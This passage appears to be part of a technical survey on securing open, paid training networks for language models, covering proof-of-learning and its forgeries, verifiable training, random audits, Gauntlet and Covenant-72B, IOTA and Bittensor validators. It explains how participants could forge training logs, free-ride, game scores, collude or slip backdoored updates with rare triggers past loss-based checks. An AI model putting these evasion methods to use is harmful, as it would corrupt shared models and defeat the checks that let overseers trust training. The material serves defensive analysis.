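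The software check is the main protection against sabotage, because the other rules mostly work only if contributors run the software unaltered. For example, each worker monitors itself and shuts down if its gradients contain invalid values or it repeatedly misses the averaging. An attacker who alters the program after admission could remove this rule. The company had no access to contributors' machines and could not directly confirm that they were doing the work. It compared the nodes present with those admitted and collected statistics that the nodes reported about themselves.

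Only company machines computed the averages across replicas. Avraham and colleagues chose this arrangement so that an unreliable contributor couldn't interrupt a round, but it also prevents contributors from returning a false average. Contributors could still send false weights, and the plain weighted average used here doesn't by itself protect against them. Each worker's share of the average depends on how many samples it reports having processed.

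Newcomers spent 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up before their weights counted in the average. They processed real batches during the last 100 of these steps, so an attacker could have sent false activations into training before its own weights counted.

The published tests cover failures, not deliberate attacks. In trials before the run, the team shut down up to five contributors, or four company machines, in the middle of an averaging round, and later rounds worked normally. Around step 40,000 of the run, many contributors left at once. This briefly disturbed the training loss, which recovered within a few thousand steps. In experiments with a model of about a billion parameters, training suffered only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%.

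A Byzantine machine can contribute arbitrary values to the average, whereas a machine that drops out contributes nothing. The run's normal loss curve suggests that nobody seriously disrupted it, but can't rule out a backdoor, since the one planted by Ersoy and colleagues hardly affected the loss.

Avraham and colleagues do not describe SENTINEL as one of Agora's components, although seven of SENTINEL's eight authors also worked on Agora. It could probably be added, because Agora's trainers already carry every activation and gradient between stages. When Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL with the kind of compression Agora uses, it caught most attacks but missed random noise added to activations. It would also need a majority of honest machines in each of Agora's middle stages, where about three quarters of the workers belonged to strangers.

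## Proving that training work was done

Pluralis Research could not directly confirm that its contributors did the work their machines reported. A contributor could remove this doubt by supplying a proof that others can check. Such a proof might support any of three claims:

- The contributor spent the computing power that training requires.
- The update follows from the prescribed data, so anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same result.
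- The update is harmless.

Proving one claim about training doesn't prove the others. For example, a participant who trains for a week on the wrong data has used the computing power, but their update doesn't come from the prescribed data.

Data poisoning shows why the third claim needs separate evidence. Suppose a model predicts y as w · x, the correct w is 2, and its current value is 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, a correct example with x = 1 and y = 2 raises w to 1.1. A poisoned example with x = 1 and y = −2 lowers it to 0.7. An honest worker who receives the poisoned example does the usual amount of work and correctly reports 0.7, and a validator who repeats the step also gets 0.7. The worker did the work and the update follows from the data, but the update makes the model worse because it moves w further from 2.

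### A log of the training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that trainers keep a log from which others can repeat parts of the run. They had two uses in mind: proving who owns a stolen model, and checking workers in distributed training. The log contains

- the model's weights after every k steps,
- the list of examples in each batch, with a signature that stops the trainer from swapping them later, and
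- the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, for each step.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the validator can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief then cannot copy the log or claim to have published it first.

The validator checks the log as follows.

1. It tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution that the trainer named. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
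2. For each epoch (one pass through the data), it measures how far the model moved between consecutive checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves.
3. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint. It accepts the interval if the two are within a distance δ of each other.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest moves because honest steps tend to be small, while a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints leaves a big jump. Checking only some intervals also reduces computation. In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, a validator who checks one 100-step interval per epoch repeats 20,000 of the 78,000 steps, or 26%. Storing the checkpoints can be a burden, since 200 checkpoints of a model the size of Pluralis-8B take up about 6.9 terabytes.

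The tolerance δ must be larger than the rounding differences between graphics cards but much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training, because a forger would have to run gradient descent backwards from the final weights. They tested several kinds of forgery but did not prove the claim in general.

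### How forgeries passed the check

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged logs with less computation than training takes. Their forger knows the final model and invents a series of checkpoints leading up to it, each within δ of the one before. The forger then makes tiny changes to the training images until training on them barely changes the model. When the validator repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, the model stays near the earlier checkpoint, which is close enough to the later one to pass.

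Each forged step takes about 31 gradient computations. On CIFAR-10, forged logs with about 1,000 steps or more passed validation. Forging 1,000 steps takes 31,000 computations, or 40% of the 78,000 needed for honest training. A faster version alters 100 batches at once and would in theory need only 310 computations. In practice the batches did not fit in memory together, so most of the saving disappeared. Both versions work only if the validator does not know the training data in advance, since it could otherwise detect the altered images.

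All seven designers of proof-of-learning then helped write a more damaging critique, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). It points out that the earlier forgery works only if the tolerance is loose. Zhang and colleagues had used 100-step intervals and a δ that let the model differ by 10%. When Fang and colleagues cut both to a tenth of those values on CIFAR-100, the forgery no longer worked. The validator chooses these settings, so it could have stopped the attack.

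Fang and colleagues' own forgery also exploits the tolerance, but it involves no training. The forger places checkpoints on a straight line from some starting weights to the final ones and logs a learning rate close to zero. Suppose a parameter has to get from 0 to 1, the tolerance δ is 0.01, and the forger logs 200 intervals of 0.005 each. When the validator repeats an interval, the parameter hardly moves. The result differs from the logged one by about 0.005, which is within the tolerance, so all 200 intervals pass. The forgery worked even against a validator who checked every interval. Producing each checkpoint takes less computation than running the model once.

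Another forgery exploits how the validator chooses which intervals to check. If the forger knows that the validator checks the five intervals per epoch in which the model's weights change most, it trains honestly for five intervals with a high learning rate, which makes those changes the largest, and invents the rest. With ten-step intervals and 390 steps per epoch, the forger trains for only 50 steps, or 13% of the epoch. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the validator picked the five honest intervals every time.

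They suggest replacing the fixed tolerance with a relative one. If g is the logged move and g′ the repeated one, the validator accepts the interval only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

In the example with 200 intervals, g′ is almost zero, so the permitted difference is too, and the forgery fails. Fang and colleagues report that α = 1 stopped every attack known at the time. However, they cannot prove that it is the best rule, and a false interval that nobody checks will go undetected whatever the tolerance. It is also unknown whether someone who knows the final weights could produce a perfectly valid log with less computation than training requires.

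These forgeries are less of a threat when the organisers of a run fix the details. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol for volunteers, a public seed determines the batches, so a worker cannot alter the images. Common training settings would likewise prevent a worker from choosing its own learning rate. But any tolerance still lets a worker add a false vector of length δ to every interval, always in the same direction. The A Little Is Enough attack relies on this kind of small, persistent shift.

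### Checking which data a model saw

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, study how to verify a claim that a model was trained on particular data. Proof-of-learning is meant to stop forgers who use less compute than honest training would take. A developer hiding forbidden data from a regulator might be willing to use more, so verifying the developer's claim requires a stricter test.

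The developer commits to a random seed for the starting weights and the order of the data, so they can't choose a convenient starting point or arrange the data to steer the model. The validator can also rerun suspicious training intervals, using a relative tolerance like the one above.

The new part is a memorisation test. For a training example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

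M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d.

In experiments with the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, memorisation was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had seen the data, and then faded. If the log lists data that produced no such peak, the trainer probably didn't use them. The validator only has to run the model on a small sample of the data, which takes much less computation than repeating the training.

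The test can also estimate how much of the listed data the trainer skipped. Suppose the validator finds that 10% of unseen examples have a jump below a certain level. If 4% of the listed training examples fall below that level, the trainer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the listed examples.

These tests add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the training run, and they catch the published attacks on proof-of-learning that work at scale. They are heuristics without a security proof, and the validator needs access to the weights and data. Choi and colleagues concede that an efficient test will almost certainly miss changes to only a few data points, so a handful of poisoned examples could go unnoticed. An accurate list of the rest of the data would still help an auditor look for harmful material.

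### Identical results on different hardware

Validators need a tolerance because honest machines do not always get identical results. Rounding depends on the order of addition, which differs between graphics cards. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. One, from *Optimistic Verifiable Training* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh), is to control the rounding. Each machine calculates with extra digits and then rounds the result. One machine may get 1.2340001 and another 1.2339998, but both round to 1.234. Results near a rounding boundary, such as 1.2345001 and 1.2344998, would still round differently, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the validator rounds the same way.

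According to Arun and colleagues, this makes training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The rounding record takes 18 megabytes per step for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, or about a terabyte over 60,000 steps. The method assumes that all differences between machines stay within the extra digits, but nothing guarantees this.

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, fix the order of the additions instead, so no record is necessary. Their software, RepOps, calculates the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry in a set order. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre card, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they tested only fine-tuning, which took 126% longer. RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and a single card per machine,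 while large runs commonly use 16-bit numbers and many cards.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If correct work always produces identical results, any difference between two workers who did the same job proves that one of them is wrong. Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, identifies which one. It is a form of refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more workers and a referee settles disputes. The referee, which may be the client, needs far less computing power than the workers. Refereed delegation needs only one honest worker, unlike a majority vote.

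Suppose two workers train for 400 steps and report different models.

1. Each sends hashes of 20 checkpoints, one for every 20 steps. The hashes match up to step 240 and differ at step 260.
2. Both workers repeat steps 241 to 260 and send a hash after each. These match up to step 252, so the dispute is about step 253.
3. Both list every operation in step 253, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists disagree.
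4. If the workers name different operations, the referee looks up the correct one in the model's definition. If their inputs differ, it traces the disputed input back to a result that both had accepted. If only the outputs differ, it recomputes that one operation.

The lists in step 3 have to match the hashes that the workers sent earlier, so a worker can't change what it reported. Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Longer runs need more rounds, but with 20 checkpoints per round the workers never repeat more than 6% of the training.

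The main drawback is that at least two workers do every job. If RepOps also makes each of them 67% slower, two workers use about 3.3 times as much computing time as ordinary training. A dishonest pair can agree on the same false result, which leaves the referee no dispute to settle. The client therefore has to find workers who are unlikely to collude, and in an open network a Sybil attacker could pose as both. Refereed delegation also can't detect poisoned examples, since the client supplies the data.

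### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. It doesn't require a second worker or a trusted validator. The trainer publishes commitments, which are short values that bind it to specific weights and data. It then writes the training step as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime, and proves that it knows values that satisfy the equations.

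A matrix product consists of long sums, and the sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2^m terms to m short rounds with random challenges. A cheating trainer would almost certainly fail one of these rounds. For functions such as exponentials, the trainer shows that every input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

Proving training is harder than proving a single model output because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and many steps involve randomness (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Early methods handled only simple models such as logistic regression. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes per training step on the image classifier VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

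Recent work has reached much larger models by proving less. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The proofs cover the model's output, the gradients and the update, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured this system, later named VeriLoRA, on one A100 card. The table gives the time in seconds for a single step.

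| Input length in tokens | Prove, 7 billion parameters | Check, 7 billion | Prove, 13 billion | Check, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 | 12 | 45 | 13 |
| 512 | 76 | 18 | 95 | 20 |
| 2,048 | 253 | 40 | 327 | 47 |

Proving 1,000 steps for the smaller model would take about 70 hours at the longest input. None of the training systems that Xia and colleagues compare proves steps that update all the weights of a large language model.

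Xia and colleagues report that proving a training step for the smaller model takes between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as running the step. These ratios are probably too high. At 2,048 tokens, the reported ratio implies that the step runs in 0.023 seconds, but the step involves more than 50 trillion operations, which take an A100 at least 0.17 seconds. The true ratio at that length is therefore at most about 1,500, which is consistent with the system designers' figure of about 1,000.

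Checking one of these proofs takes far longer than repeating the step, so volunteers who train on public data are better off recomputing each other's work. The proofs are mainly useful when the data or weights must stay secret, as with the hospital that cannot show its records to other peers. Xia and colleagues list another LoRA system with faster checks, taking under 0.2 seconds, but its designers do not report the size of the model.

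Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving each training step. In their protocol, the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that data. The work this requires does not depend on how long the training took. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second. These times are for the model's main operations, measured separately, not for a complete proof.

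Such a proof doesn't show that anyone did the training or which data they used. It can give some evidence that the model is harmless if the auditor tests its behaviour on dangerous requests. But a model with a backdoor would pass these tests unless they happened to include its secret trigger.

### What random audits deter

When proving or repeating every step takes too much computation, the trainer can commit to every step and let a validator check a random sample. Xia and colleagues recommend this for zero-knowledge proofs. They cite a similar system that instead repeats the sampled parts on trusted hardware. That system made training 11% to 36% slower and, for a 14-billion-parameter model, stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples.

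Suppose a validator checks each step with a probability of 5%, and every check of a false step succeeds. A cheat who falsifies 20 steps escapes with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. To catch this cheat 99% of the time, the validator would have to check about 21% of all steps.

A cheat who falsifies only one step escapes 95% of the time. Let G be the gain from that step and P the penalty, and suppose the cheat loses the gain if caught. Cheating then pays on average unless

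0.05 · P > 0.95 · G,

so the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. If the validator checks only 1% of steps, it must be more than 99 times the gain. At the 5% rate, a penalty of 19G also deters larger frauds. Falsifying 20 steps would bring in 20G, but the chance of getting caught is 64%, so a penalty of about 11G is enough.

Large penalties make false alarms more harmful to honest workers. If rounding differences cause one check in 1,000 to fail for an honest worker, a worker who is checked 50 times has about a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty. Identical results across machines therefore matter for fairness as well as security. The organisers also need something to take away, such as a deposit or unpaid rewards, because an anonymous participant could otherwise leave without being penalised.

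Random audits work best against participants who want to save effort, because skipping one step saves almost nothing and someone who skips 100 of 1,000 steps escapes detection only 0.6% of the time. A saboteur may need only one false step and may not care about the penalty, so clipping or another robust rule is still needed to limit the damage a single step can do.

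## Scoring and paying contributors to open training networks

Payment gives contributors an income they could lose, but it also gives them a reason to cheat. Most cheats in a paid network want rewards without doing the training. They don't want to ruin the model, because their income might end with it. A contributor can copy someone else's update, submit one update under several names, or send a plausible vector without training (free-riding). Contributors can also collude with the validators who score them. Sabotage is still possible, and a saboteur can earn rewards while waiting to attack.

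### Paying for execution or for usefulness

A network that recomputes work or requires cryptographic proofs pays contributors for following instructions, so it has to treat any departure as an error, even one that helps training. Suppose the instructions call for 400,000 tokens per round and a contributor with a faster machine trains on 800,000. A validator who repeats the prescribed calculation gets a different result and rejects the better update.

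Lidin and colleagues instead pay for usefulness, measured by how much an update lowers the model's loss. Their mechanism, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. The company Templar AI used one of Bittensor's separate markets, called subnets, to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and anyone could join without approval.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

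In each round, every peer publishes a compressed update Δ, and a validator first runs checks that take little compute. The update must be in the right format and arrive within a short window at the end of the round. Peers also send two values from each of the model's tensors (its blocks of parameters), which the validator compares with those in its own copy. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each step moved a parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate, so the average difference divided by the learning rate gave roughly the number of steps a peer was out of date. The limit was 3 steps.

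The loss test takes more computation, so the validator applied it to only five random peers per round. It calculates

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the loss, θ is the current model, D is a random sample of training data and β is a step size below the learning rate. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.990, the score is 0.010. Scores vary a lot between rounds even for a peer that never changes its behaviour, but rankings within a round are more consistent. The validator turns these rankings into a long-term rating with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

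To detect copying, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own data in each round and repeats the loss test on them. A peer that trained on its assigned data should lower the loss there more than on random data. The validator keeps a running score,

μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · s,

where γ sets how slowly the score changes, and s is 1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps more on the random data. If the assigned data win in 80% of tests, μ settles around 0.6. With a copied update, each sample wins about half the time and μ stays near 0. Every failed cheap check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to 24% of its value.

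A peer's final score is μ times its rating. Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score in the network from every score and pays in proportion to the square of the result. Squaring favours one strong peer over several weak ones. If an operator with a score of 4 after the subtraction split the same computers between two peers that scored 2 each, the payment would fall from 16 units to 8. Gauntlet averages the updates from the 15 highest-scoring peers with equal weight and ignores the rest.

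### What could pass the tests

The attacks in the last column follow from the way the checks work. Lidin and colleagues did not test them.

| Check | What it catches | What could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Upload window and format | Missing, late or malformed updates | A false update sent on time |
| Synchronization | Peers that train an outdated model | A peer that keeps its copy current but hardly trains |
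| Loss on random data | Updates that make the model worse on average | A backdoor with a rare trigger |
| Assigned against random data | Copies and duplicate registrations | A copy plus a little training on the assigned data |
| Long-term rating | One lucky round | A good record followed by one harmful update |

Suppose one test text in a million contains the backdoor's trigger, and the loss on such texts rises by 5. This raises the average loss by 0.000005, which is 1/2,000 of the 0.010 reduction that the same update might achieve on other texts. A copy with a little extra training can pass because s depends only on which sample improved more, not by how much.

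A good record helps an attacker because at least ten of the 15 updates in each average have not passed the validator's loss test in that round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad update could do damage before the sender's score falls. They scale all updates to the same length and report that this greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers, but they give no figures. But in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, only the sign of the averaged update counted. If 14 honest values for a parameter add up to 0.3 and the attacker sends −0.5, the parameter moves a full step in the attacker's direction.

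The payment formula has a loophole too. If honest peers score 10 and a copier has the lowest score, 0, the copier earns nothing. But if the copier registers a second peer that deliberately scores −5, the squared differences from the lowest score become 225 for each honest peer and 25 for the copier. The copier then earns a ninth of an honest peer's pay without training. A validator could close this loophole by paying nothing for scores of zero or less.

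### High scores without training

Free-riders can also predict the next update, as Xu, Jia and colleagues showed in *ACE* (2024). The attack starts from the last overall update and corrects it for the model's latest change, using a curvature estimate from the previous two or three rounds. The result resembles what the honest participants are about to send. In one test, prediction took 0.004 seconds per round, while training took 1.10 seconds. The attack raised free-riders' scores under five scoring methods, including some that use secret validation data, and six countermeasures failed to stop it. These tests used ten participants and small image classifiers.

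Gauntlet's assigned-data test should catch a pure prediction for the same reason it catches a copy. A cheater could again add a little training on the assigned data, which would take more than 0.004 seconds but less time than honest work.

Other attackers design their updates to change the scores directly. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, simulated five participants under scoring rules that compare the joint model with and without each participant. One attack raised the attacker's score by 236% on average when participants had similar data and by 39% when they did not, but the attacker needed the scorer's entire validation set. Lowering a rival's score required only 1% to 3% of that set.

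Both attacks also require the cheat to see everyone else's updates first, which Pejo and colleagues describe as a hypothetical worst case. In Gauntlet, the last peer to upload can normally do this, because peers upload to storage that all the others can read. But Gauntlet tests each update separately on the current model, so a cheat can't lower a rival's loss score by distorting the joint model.

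### Covenant-72B

Gauntlet's largest run produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that peers trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens without an approved list of participants. Each peer was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 cards. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

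Compression kept communication times short. From each block of 4,096 values, a peer sends the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduces the block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Peers carry over most of what they leave out to later rounds.

This compression conflicts with some of the robust rules described earlier. Each peer sends only one value in 64, so a coordinate-wise median would nearly always be zero. If 16 honest peers chose their positions independently, an attacker would be the only sender at 78% of the positions it picked. Honest peers' choices probably overlap more than independent choices would, since all peers train the same model. Covenant-72B scales updates relative to their median length so that no single peer dominates, then takes a plain average.

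On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator selected 16.9, leaving out about 31%. That share doesn't measure cheating, because the validator could include at most 20 updates in the average. Even if every submission had been perfect, it would have left out at least 4.4 per round. At most 3.1 per round, or 13% of submissions, were left out while places were still free. Lidin and colleagues write that the filter removes submissions that seem poor or in bad faith, such as suspected copies, but they give no counts.

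At least 70 different identities contributed over the run. The report calls this a lower limit on the number of participants because an identity can change owners. But one operator can hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent operators.

The table compares the model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two models trained in data centres and INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved participants only.

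| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B leads on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because a short final phase of training on better data raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1.

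The run shows that strangers can train a competent model of this size for pay. It is much weaker evidence of resistance to attack, because nobody knows how many peers attacked or how hard they tried, and the benchmarks can't rule out a backdoor. To test resistance deliberately, the organisers would plant known cheats among the peers, as Gorbunov and colleagues did with 7 of 16, and measure how many the validator caught, how long that took and how many honest peers it excluded. Neither report on Gauntlet describes such a test. The simulations for the 1.2-billion-parameter run included only a peer that was three rounds behind and a peer with twice the usual data, and the ratings identified both.

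The price of the hardware discourages some attackers. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting the hardware for one Covenant peer costs about $50 an hour, and argues that almost nobody can afford to join. At that price, an attacker who wanted nine of the 17 or so places in the average would pay about $450 an hour, less any rewards, though a backdoor might need fewer places.

### IOTA and shared pipelines

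Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, runs a different Bittensor subnet. At first, each contributor trained a whole model and only the best model earned a reward, which encouraged contributors to keep their models to themselves. In 2025 the company replaced this with IOTA, which splits one model into pipeline stages and pays each contributor by the number of backward passes it processes. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns the layers and starts each phase of training.

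*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* describes a network that pays contributors for executing the training computation, and acknowledges that they can't earn more by improving the algorithm. A validator secretly picks a contributor, copies its state, repeats its work and compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. Contributors can't tell when they are being checked, so they can't behave well only at those times. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors, so an activation vector with the right direction but ten times the right length would still get a perfect score, and only a separate check could catch the error.

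IOTA also changes butterfly all-reduce so that two contributors average each slice of the weights, and every pair in a stage shares exactly one slice. With 50 contributors there are 1,225 slices. Anyone who returns false averages disagrees with nearly all partners, and in the primer's example with ten deceptive contributors, all ten stand out. Colluders could compare their lists of slices, although the primer argues that they can't collude because each knows only its own. Ten colluders would find 45 slices shared by two of their group, or 3.7% of the total, and could return matching false values for those.

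CLASP is meant to trace bad results to a particular machine. Each batch takes a random path through one contributor per stage, and the orchestrator records the path and the final loss. Validators then compare the average loss of the batches each contributor handled. Suppose there are five stages of five contributors, the normal loss is 4.5, and one contributor raises it by 10%. Its batches average 4.95. Contributors in other stages average 4.59, because a fifth of their batches also pass through the bad contributor. Honest contributors in the same stage handle none of those batches and average 4.5.

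An attacker who knows where its output goes could use this method to frame a rival. If it spoils only the batches that go to one contributor in the next stage, both of them average 4.59, so the averages don't show which one is guilty. The primer assumes that contributors in different stages don't cooperate and that the reported losses are true. CLASP would also miss a backdoor like Ersoy and colleagues', which hardly changed the loss. The primer tested CLASP only in a simple simulation with invented losses, and the first release of IOTA did not include it.

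IOTA's public launch in June 2025, which let anyone help train a model with 15 billion parameters, provides some direct evidence of attacks. Cruz reports that the system failed almost immediately because of overload and adversarial attacks, but doesn't explain what the attackers did or how much each cause contributed. Macrocosmos then spent months on a smaller model. Its later Orion-100B run split a model with 100 billion parameters across 48 selected graphics cards for about two days. Orion isn't open to everyone yet, so the run is not evidence that it is secure against strangers.

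### Who checks the validators

On Bittensor, several validators can score the same contributors. Each validator locks up tokens as a stake, and other token holders can add to it. The ledger combines the scores by a rule called Yuma consensus, which takes the median weighted by stake and cuts any higher score down to it. If validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a contributor 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.3 and the 0.9 counts as 0.3. A validator with a small stake can therefore do little to raise the score of a contributor it favors, but one with more than half the stake sets the median alone.

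Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025 and found that a small number of accounts held most of the stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of it, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts together held a majority. Contributors' rewards also correlated more strongly with their own stake than with their performance scores. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project. Their data end just before a major change to Bittensor's rules, so current figures may differ.

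Validators can free-ride as well. Evaluating updates takes a lot of computation, the scores are public, and validators earn more when they agree with the majority. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) reports that some validators copied others' scores and received equal or higher rewards. The proposed remedy is for validators to publish a hash of their scores and reveal the scores later, so that copiers have only old scores. This helps only if old scores are noticeably worse than new ones. Gauntlet's long-term ratings are meant to be stable, so copying old ones is probably still profitable.

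Hiding scores also doesn't stop validators from colluding with contributors. The Opentensor paper suggests occasional tests with known answers and penalties that grow as the tests become rarer, by the same logic as random audits, but leaves this to future work.

Gauntlet depends on one validator in particular. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest stake supplied the saved copies of the model and the list of peers whose updates entered the average. If that validator were Byzantine, it could fill the list with other Byzantine peers. Other validators could repeat the loss tests, since the updates are public, but this would protect the run only if peers had some way to reject the list. Both of Templar's runs also sent all updates through commercial cloud storage, and IOTA can't run without its orchestrator.

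The ledger also has operators. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people jointly control upgrades to the network, and that Covenant AI's founder accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling that group and suspending payments to the company's subnets. Steeves denied being able to suspend such payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours of the announcement that Covenant AI was leaving. Because Bittensor pays rewards and holds stakes in TAO, a fall in its price also reduces what a cheat stands to lose.
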